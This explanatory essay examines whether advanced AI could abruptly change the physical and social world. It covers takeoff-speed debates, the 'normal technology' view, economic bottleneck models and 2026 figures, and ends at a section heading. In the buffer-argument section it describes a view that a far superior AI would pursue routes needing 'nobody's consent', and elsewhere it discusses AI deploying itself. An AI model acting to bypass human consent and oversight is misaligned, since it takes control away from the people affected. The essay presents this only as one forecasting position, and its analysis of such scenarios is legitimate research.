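# Could advanced AI make the physical and social world change suddenly?

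## What the question asks and what would count as sudden change

The slow-change assumption is the belief that the physical and social world next year will be much like this year's. People rarely state it, but they rely on it when they plan ahead. A bank that makes a thirty-year mortgage loan assumes that the borrower's line of work, and the town around the house, will last most of that time. A student who starts a four-year degree expects employers to want the skill at the end of it. Legislators can spend years on a law because they expect roughly the same conditions when it takes effect, and a navy that orders a warship now plans to sail it for decades. The question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make this assumption fail abruptly, within a few years or less, and whether the time it takes to build, ship and experiment would prevent that failure or only delay it.

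### The inductive case for slow change

The assumption of continuity has an excellent record. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker criticizes the habit of dismissing every forecast of upheaval, but he grants that most predicted catastrophes never arrive and that continuity is a reasonable default for most questions on most days. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,000 predictions over several decades from 284 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Setting a trend aside because of a clever argument is roughly what these experts did. Their predictions barely beat chance, and simple statistical models that extended recent trends did better.

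Extending a trend can still mean predicting great change, though, depending on which trend is extended. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and raw computing capacity by more than 200% a year. Extending the trend in US gross domestic product (GDP) for ten years gives a somewhat richer version of today, while extending a yearly tripling of computing capacity for the same period gives a 59,000-fold increase. The computing trend may well break long before then, but Tetlock's evidence doesn't show which of the two trends is the better guide.

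Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, describes experts who are supposed to catch rare exceptions but fall back on the usual rule instead. They are right nearly every time, but their judgment adds nothing to the rule. When several of them rely on the same rule, their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. A long run of years without sudden change is good evidence that the next year will be similar only while the causes of that stability remain in place.

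Whether change could be sudden depends partly on what has kept it slow. One cause is that humans have done all the research, and global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Machines that can do research would remove that cause, but that alone would not make concrete set faster or planning committees meet more often.

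In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture at Oxford, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) asks his audience to explain how the world will stay normal, given what AI already does and how fast it is improving. He expects AI systems to design their own successors by the end of 2028, and thinks that work which used to take ten years might then take one. Clark helps to run a company that sells the technology, and his lecture contains many more predictions than explanations of how gains in software would reach factories and towns. But his challenge is fair, and anyone answering it has to say which parts of the world would stay normal and why.

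### Three layers of the world

Knowledge and software are the layer that changes fastest. A new program costs almost nothing to copy and can reach a billion devices overnight. The second layer is social life and institutions, which includes jobs, habits, prices, schools, courts and elections. The third is physical stock, meaning buildings, roads, power plants and machines.

Physical stock changes slowly because only a small share of it is replaced each year. If buildings last fifty years and builders only replace the ones that wear out, 2% of the stock is new each year. Even if builders triple that rate, about 70% of the old buildings are still standing five years later. A society can therefore have new designs for everything and still live among old things for a long time.

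Institutions are slow in a different way, which MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate by imagining the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and Hiroshima would be bombed three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. History would follow the same course, only faster, if everything sped up equally, but people would not speed up and many institutions keep fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this is equivalent to a century at its ordinary pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

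The layers can affect one another. Some knowledge needs slow or expensive experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or high-energy physics. Institutions also sometimes change quickly. In March 2020, schools and offices emptied within weeks, while the buildings stayed the same. A claim that "the world" will or will not change suddenly is therefore hard to assess without knowing which layer it refers to.

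### Doubling times

Doubling time is the usual measure of how fast a quantity grows. A quantity growing continuously at a yearly rate g doubles in about 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If growth compounds once a year at a rate r, the doubling time is log(2)/log(1 + r) years. The two formulas give similar results at low rates, but the difference matters more at high rates. At 30%, the first gives 2.3 years and the second gives 2.6. The table uses yearly compounding.

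| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Growth forecasts that seem to differ only in degree can imply quite different lives. In May 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark predicted economic growth of 3–5% a year, against the 20–30% that more enthusiastic forecasters expected, partly because he expected digital advances to meet resistance in the physical world. At 5%, the economy doubles in about fourteen years and a thirty-year mortgage still makes some sense, while at 30% it doubles in less than three years.

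### Christiano's yardstick

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean either the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it or the period in which AI's effects on the world accelerate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for the second. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely.

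"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's slow takeoff. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years would mean growth of 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate. China grew at about 10% a year in its fastest decades, when it started from poverty and could copy foreign technology. Christiano's slow takeoff would require almost twice that rate from the whole world, including rich countries, and would be followed by a year in which output doubles again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days. By his definitions, Christiano's slow takeoff would most naturally count as moderate.

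Christiano chose the threshold with history in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for any doubling in n years that lacked an earlier doubling within 4n years. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, where the data are very thin. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years. This is a reasonable inductive argument against a fast takeoff, but it gives no reason to expect a decade of little change, because a slow takeoff would fit the pattern.

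In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano makes a theoretical argument that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. A somewhat worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, would have nearly as large an impact, so weaker systems should have transformed the world before AGI arrives. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

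Output is an awkward measure of takeoff, and Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, prefers physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would then happen in each calendar year. On the "fast" view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also requires machines to automate the physical side of making AI, so the change is visible earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect only a modest speed-up in research, or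 perhaps just enough help to keep it from stagnating.

### Fast, discontinuous and unnoticed change

A change can be fast without being discontinuous, that is, without jumping away from its earlier course. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a company whose AI could fully replace its employees might multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year, and that this would not require a jump.

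*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the same thing can happen to output. Suppose that AI accounts for one five-thousandth of the economy and grows smoothly by a factor of ten every year, while everything else grows at 2%. Total growth is then about 2% in the first year, 4% in the second, 19% in the third and 144% in the fourth. The economy more than doubles in the fourth year after growing only 26% over the previous three, so there is no earlier four-year period in which it doubles. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although nothing jumped. The example assumes that the value of what AI produces can keep growing tenfold every year as the volume rises, which is doubtful because prices tend to fall when something becomes abundant.

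Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate and a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, expects real discontinuities, but he also argues that smooth progress can look abrupt to people without the right measure. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while its later rise from 66 to 200, also in a single year, transforms society.

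People can notice a change well after it happens, and official statistics may not reveal it sooner. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that US AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and call this growth largely invisible in conventional statistics. The price of any given level of AI ability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises, so revenues grow only moderately. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, quotes their warning that a finance ministry projecting its revenue ten years ahead from the conventional figures will give too little weight to a sudden loss of taxes on wages. The warning is sensible, but the 2,000% figure measures growth in how much machine cognition of a fixed quality the industry can supply. If users get little from the extra supply, GDP has missed nothing very important, and the world has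 changed much less than the industry has.

People may be late to recognize faster growth even when the figures are clear. In a discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant imagines US output doubling in fifteen years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would not accept that growth had entered a new phase until the end of the seven years, when most of the change had already happened.

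The main question for planning is whether people have time to adjust, so a change counts as sudden here if it takes a few years or less when it would ordinarily take decades. This includes changes that happen without a jump and changes that people saw coming.

### The buffer argument

The usual reason for thinking that AI will not bring such a change grants a good deal about AI itself. It runs as follows.

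1. AI gets much better at thinking, perhaps very quickly.
2. Large effects on the world need someone to move matter or persuade people.
3. Moving matter and persuading people have their own speeds, which better thinking does little to raise.
4. So people have time to notice what is happening and respond.

The physical buffer is the delay between what AI can think or compute and what changes in the material world. Construction, transport, experiments and physical work cause this delay. Persuasion is a separate obstacle, so we can't estimate how long it takes to start a bank run from the years it takes to build a power station.

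The third step requires these activities to stay slow even as AI improves, including the AI that runs the construction machinery. The fourth also requires that the change be visible early and that institutions can act on what they see. The first of these conditions is doubtful in Cotra's fast scenario, where physical technology barely changes during the months when AI pulls far ahead, so the buffer hides the effects as well as delaying them. The second may also fail, because institutions belong to the layer that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to lag.

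Four positions differ over where the argument holds:

- On the view that institutions and adoption set the pace, all four steps are sound, and the slowness of people and organisations would hold AI back even where no matter had to move.
- Economists who think that the hardest tasks hold back all the rest accept the third step and extend it, since whatever machines still do badly limits total output however cheap everything else becomes.
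- Those who expect an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, accept the third step for the early years and reject it after that, so the time that the fourth step promises runs out.
- Yudkowsky and others who believe that a far superior intelligence could get round the slow steps reject the third step outright, and the fourth with it, because such an AI would look for routes that need little construction and nobody's consent.

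## The view that institutions and adoption set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that institutions and adoption will set the pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They present this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities. They leave out military AI, partly because much of it is classified.

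Narayanan and Kapoor think their case would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because a better model changes little until someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product and organisations rearrange their work around it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when there is a breakthrough.

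### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require new kinds of firm, new norms and new laws.

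The limit on invention matters least to their argument. It exists partly because AI researchers habitually crowd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, which nearly all current systems depend on.

On innovation, they contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and within hours it was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but over more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which produced better software. Losing a chess game harms no one, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, but a car company can expand each round of road tests only as far as safety permits.

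The most detailed reply to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If driving software needed twenty years, that is probably because it learned far less from each mile than a person does, and nobody has shown that future AI must have the same weakness.

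This is a good answer about learning, but a self-driving car's makers must still prove that it is safe. The United States has roughly one road death for every hundred million miles driven. To be 95% confident that their car does no worse, the makers need about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the car learned. Less serious crashes are more common and give an earlier indication. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, could also drive the 300 million miles in ten months. The wait therefore depends on how many unproven cars the authorities allow on the roads, whatever the car's abilities.

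Organisations also rely on a great deal of knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced nurse, for example, may know which consultant wants a phone call at three in the morning. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the loop of trial and correction to run separately in each industry, and for complex work in each organisation, with privacy rules limiting what firms can pool. But new employees lack this knowledge too, and acquire it by watching and asking. An AI that learned as well as a strong new recruit could do the same, and might then pass what it had learned to all its copies. Whether AI can learn on the job like this is a question about capability, which the four stages don't help to answer.

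Caution also slows adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor collected about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods such as regression, and none used modern methods. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a sepsis-detection tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was flagging cases that doctors had already identified.

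The AI Futures Project thinks such examples describe the most cautious buyers, and that the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may have spent years on sepsis tools, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. It also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

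Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys used different questions, and all of them are old by late 2026. They do show that professionals will take up a general-purpose tool without waiting for their employers, which no hospital doctor could have done with the sepsis software. This makes the slow adoption of the 2010s a weaker guide to future adoption.

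### Forty years of electrification

The main precedent for diffusion is the electrification of factories. Before electricity, one large steam engine drove a whole plant through gears and belts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric source and left the rest alone, which gained them little. They gained more once they laid out the factory around the production line, which they could do because electricity can go wherever a machine needs it. The new layout changed how they hired, trained and supervised people, and firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor take this history from the economist Paul David, who found that dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station.

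Part of those forty years was spent working out the new factory layout and part on rebuilding. AI might shorten the design work because, unlike a dynamo, it can help redesign the factory that uses it. It does much less for an owner whose old building will be usable for another twenty years. Office work may require little rebuilding, in which case whether AI adoption is as slow as electrification was depends on how quickly people can change their habits, contracts and chains of command.

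Whether early AI adoption looks fast or slow depends on what one measures. In a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%, but they were expensive, while a chatbot is free to try. Most people also used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

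The AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use measure importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, for example, and an official could get a tariff schedule from a chatbot in one sitting. The objection holds for individual decisions but is less persuasive for the economy as a whole, where a tool that people use for 1% of their hours has to be extraordinarily valuable in those hours to matter much.

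Narayanan and Kapoor used to think that AI only seems to be arriving faster than earlier technologies, but in the guide they accept that something has changed. People used to get a new technology gradually as prices fell, which gave them time to learn, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn and reorganise.

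The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised a different doubt in his 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Mounk recalls a technologist who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. He shares Narayanan's impatience with such forecasts, but a change on the scale of electricity seems abnormal to him even if it takes decades. For anyone making plans, the pace of the change matters more than whether it is called normal, and Narayanan told Mounk to expect "decades, not months or years".

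### The 2026 keynote

Narayanan restated the framework on 9 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. By then, AI had already changed his own field a good deal. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future impacts unlike past ones. His example of such a discontinuity was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

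That qualification is an important change. The original essay claimed to hold however fast AI methods improved. A footnote in the guide then conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In Seoul, the exception for self-improvement became part of the thesis.

Narayanan nevertheless argued that self-improvement in a laboratory would not suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguished four things that people often confuse, none of which implies any of the others: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A company might announce self-improvement when its system had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. He compared this process to older software that tuned models automatically. Replacing the ideas of the hundreds of thousands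 of researchers who now contribute to AI would be a far larger achievement. Even then, he said, medical treatments would have to go through clinical trials.

More surprisingly, he thinks that existing models could already transform the economy over a couple of decades, because the obstacles are reliability, integration with other systems, regulation and unwritten professional knowledge. A new model release does not remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor, mentioned in *At a glance*, list a May 2025 essay on their website called *AGI is not a milestone*, with the summary that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

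The keynote's main new evidence concerned reliability. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, succeeds 70% of the time. It may complete the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, in which case a firm can hand those tasks over. Or it may fail unpredictably on three attempts in ten at any task, and then somebody has to check everything. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings:

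- consistency over repeated attempts
- robustness when the environment changes slightly
- calibration, meaning whether the agent can tell that it has failed
- operational safety, meaning whether a failure can be undone

They applied the measures to models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

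Small differences in reliability matter a lot in long jobs. If a job has ten steps and every one must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A firm might therefore see little benefit from years of improvement and then a large one quite quickly, so slow progress on reliability doesn't guarantee slow automation.

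Narayanan's main example was software engineering, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. He divided their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if it took no time, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are growing.

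Deciding and delivering may not stay with humans, however. By November, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* described its most capable generally available model as working for days on loosely defined problems, testing its own work and coordinating hundreds of other agents. That work includes some deciding and some delivering. Narayanan had also told his audience that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Physicists can check a solution once they have it, and Narayanan had expected AI to do best where checking is possible. But AI's abilities are expanding quickly compared with the decades-long timescale of this argument.

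### Cowen's human bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen is as optimistic about the technology as the people who build it, but he reaches a similar forecast. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that the better AI gets, the more the humans around it will limit what it achieves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate at which regulators approve drugs becomes the constraint. Energy shortages and employees who dislike AI can also be constraints.

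Cowen also uses the economists' O-ring model, in which the worst performer limits how well the whole group performs. A basketball team with one poor defender, for example, concedes shots to whichever opponent that player should be guarding. Cowen expects that people will soon be the worst performers when they work with AI, and that most of the benefit of a more intelligent model will then be lost. Economists have developed this idea into a general theory of growth with weak links.

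Cowen also relies on cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. Much of American output already comes from government and from sectors that depend on government subsidies. He doesn't expect them to use AI well soon, and points to university faculty senate meetings as evidence.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth were 2.5% instead of 2%, the economy would be 16% larger after thirty years. That is worth having, but most people wouldn't notice the difference from one year to the next. Cowen bases his guess on growth in North America, which has stayed fairly close to 2% through wars, depressions and the whole of industrialisation. He admits that he can't explain this. The pattern should still be taken seriously, but it is hard to know whether it would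 continue if AI gave firms workers they could copy.

His bottlenecks are most convincing where people have to remain in the process. A drug regulator has legal authority, so no company can replace it with something faster. Employees don't have that protection, so a firm has a reason to take them out of the work once they perform worse than its AI, and a new firm need not hire them at all. The O-ring argument therefore predicts slow growth only for as long as AI can't do the whole job.

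### Whether AI could deploy itself

The boldest reply to this position is that a sufficiently capable AI would do the work of getting itself adopted. Skilled people can already overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen describe. Consultants fit new systems into old workflows, trainers teach the staff, salespeople win over nervous managers, and lawyers and lobbyists deal with the rules. Such people are scarce and expensive, but an AI that could do any job could do theirs too, running as many copies as the work required. It might redesign a company's procedures, offer a month's free trial, and share what it learned from one client with the copies serving all the others. Once some firms had adopted it, their rivals would have to do the same.

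This reply assumes the capability in dispute. If "any job" includes the jobs of integrating AI and earning trust for it, then the conclusion follows from the definition. But the definition doesn't settle when such an AI will exist, or whether the systems of the next few years will be close enough to count. A self-deploying AI would need to be reliable and to learn on the job, and Narayanan finds both abilities lagging. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) accepts this and says that the whole debate now depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. theahura thinks the burden of proof on that question has shifted to the doubters, since developers can record people doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

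Some of the delay has causes other than a shortage of labour. A patient in a trial has to take the drug for as long as the trial lasts. A legislature may not sit until autumn. A licensing board can refuse an application, however good it is. People who believe in self-deployment point to Uber, which broke local laws as it expanded and relied on its customers to defend it afterwards. Uber's case shows that a determined company can push past regulators, but it took years. Narayanan observes that AI has already made it easier to file lawsuits, and a union or a rival company could use the same tools to slow a rollout.

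Some of the friction is also a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems, "and should be". They are recommending the limits as well as predicting them, and their prediction depends on how willing governments and firms are to keep those limits in place despite competitive pressure.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, describes a small test of self-deployment. He asked the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects cities are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced the first issues, a marketing plan and prices. A consultant might have charged a good deal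 for this work, but customers still have to decide whether to buy the service. Mollick also calls the model only "almost" an AGI, by a definition that covers only tasks done on a computer and so leaves out most actual jobs.

The AI Futures Project makes a narrower argument, based on a scenario in which only AI companies, the government and the military have to adopt AI early. The companies face little regulation and are better at using AI than anyone else. Hospitals and law firms could lag for decades while AI sped up AI research inside a few laboratories. The group expects this feedback loop to begin within two to ten years of when it wrote. It concedes that factories and robots present higher barriers.

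This version also relies on the disputed assumption that automated research would lead to systems far beyond human ability. But it doesn't assume that AI can already do every job, and slow diffusion through the wider economy doesn't rebut it. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue that external limits would still constrain whatever the laboratories produced, but they left the military out of their analysis and so have no reply about it.

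### The figures at the end of 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 real freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the results with work by paid professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025, and the best score had risen to 16.1% by the following summer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier, and about 21% for the strongest rival in its table.

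The index comes close to measuring paid work but leaves out most of what Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about. A freelance project starts with written instructions and ends with a file, and nobody has to reorganise a department to use it. The score also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same 41% of projects on a second attempt, which is the distinction Narayanan drew in Seoul. A client has to check the result to know whether the agent succeeded, and can't yet leave the checking to software. When the evaluators tried AI judges on earlier models, the judges' scores were up to three times too high.

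AI's results are more modest when it is tested on an organisation's own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found in October that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In February, AI had failed every task that one of their colleagues set it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. An assistant who meets two-thirds of the requirements can save a colleague a lot of time without replacing them.

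National statistics have hardly moved. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an ordinary rate. In the same month the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That figure measures the effect of spending on constructing and equipping the buildings, much of which goes on imports. It is almost no evidence of whether the AI inside them is making anyone more productive.

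All four positions on sudden change allow for the combination of 41.3% and 2.1%, so these figures don't prove that institutions set the pace.

| Position | AI scores on work tasks | Output per hour in 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and adoption set the pace | Can rise at any speed | Ordinary, and for years to come | A large rise soon after AI becomes capable |
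| The hardest tasks hold back the rest | Rise quickly on some tasks | Small gains | Very fast growth while essential tasks stay slow |
| An industrial explosion comes later | Rise quickly | Ordinary until robots build robots | Plentiful capable robots and no faster growth |
| A far superior intelligence gets round the slow steps | Rise, then accelerate inside the laboratories | Ordinary until very late | Vastly superhuman AI for years in an otherwise ordinary world |

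Cowen's modest forecast would be hard to confirm, because productivity growth often varies by more than half a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

The August 2024 survey estimated that using AI in 0.5–3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, so each hour of use added about a quarter of an hour's output. If use spread to 40% of hours with the same benefit per hour, output per hour would rise by 10%. Over twenty years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is Cowen's guess. Over three years, it would be more than three points a year, a clear signal that economists would easily notice. Better models should also raise the benefit per hour, so the gain could be larger in both cases.

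Data on freelance work may let us test this view sooner than the national accounts will. Institutions should delay AI least here, because a client who buys one floor plan or one animation has no old workflow to protect and no committee to consult. If agents can do two-fifths of such projects and the prices and volume of human freelance work have barely changed a year from now, adoption is slow even under the easiest conditions, and that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If that market collapses within months, that would show that their view that adoption takes decades doesn't apply to work people can buy one piece at a time, though it would be much weaker evidence about hospitals.

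## The view that the hardest tasks hold back all the rest

Many economists would expect growth to speed up only gradually even if every firm adopted each new AI system on the day of its release and no committee or regulator stood in the way. Production needs many different tasks, and the ones that machines do badly would limit the gains from the others. These economists call a task a weak link if production can't do without it and it improves slowly.

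Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, makes this case for general readers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well speed up growth. But, like Cowen, he notes that US growth has stayed near 2% a year despite electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, partly because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay concludes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that growth may have needed all those inventions just to stay at 2%.

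Cowen has no explanation for that steady rate. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have a model that offers one.

### How free tasks can add so little

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a set of tasks whose outputs combine into a total, Y:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y_i is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes both exponents negative. A task with a large output then adds only a small term to the sum, and a task with unlimited output adds nothing. The terms for the scarce tasks keep the sum above zero, so the total stays finite. The total can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, however much the economy produces of everything else.

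With σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the total is 1 divided by the sum of all the 1/Y_i. If two tasks each have an output of 10, the total is 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5. If the first task's output becomes unlimited, the total doubles to 1/0.1, or 10, and no further progress on that task can raise it. The same arithmetic applies to a job whose steps are done in sequence, such as Narayanan's software project.

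In a whole economy, the gain depends on the share of costs that the free tasks used to account for. If tasks with share s of costs become free and nobody changes jobs, output rises by the factor (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)), which is 1/(1−s) when σ = 0.5. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. If tasks with a 95% share became free, output would be 20 times as large.

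Each additional tenth of tasks made free therefore raises output by a larger proportion than the last. Again with σ = 0.5, making the first tenth free adds 11% to output. Going from 80% to 90% doubles it, and going from 90% to 100% removes the limit on output.

A lower σ makes the gains smaller. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making software free raises output by less than 1%, and making 95% of tasks free multiplies it by only 3.6. They also consider an AI that does all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of GDP. This would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

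All these figures assume that the people who used to do the free tasks contribute nothing afterwards. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain is much larger. In a car factory where σ is close to zero, so that tasks combine in fixed proportions, free wheels add no cars if the wheelmakers sit idle, but many if they build chassis instead. For an economy in which people do all the remaining work, the factor becomes (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

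| σ | 2% of tasks free, nobody moves | 2% free, workers move | 95% free, nobody moves | 95% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 20 | 400 |

The figures for workers who move are upper limits, because the remaining tasks need equipment as well as people. Suppose that cognitive labour, manual labour and capital each account for a third of costs, and that σ is 0.5. If AI took over the cognitive work, output would rise by half if none of the office workers moved to manual work, and would double if all of them did. Any further gain would require more machines, buildings and land.

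The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these numbers are upper limits for σ, since firms can also respond to prices by handing whole tasks to machines. They also look at computers' share of income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. We can't infer from σ which tasks will stay scarce once machines can learn new ones.

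### What automation did after 1950

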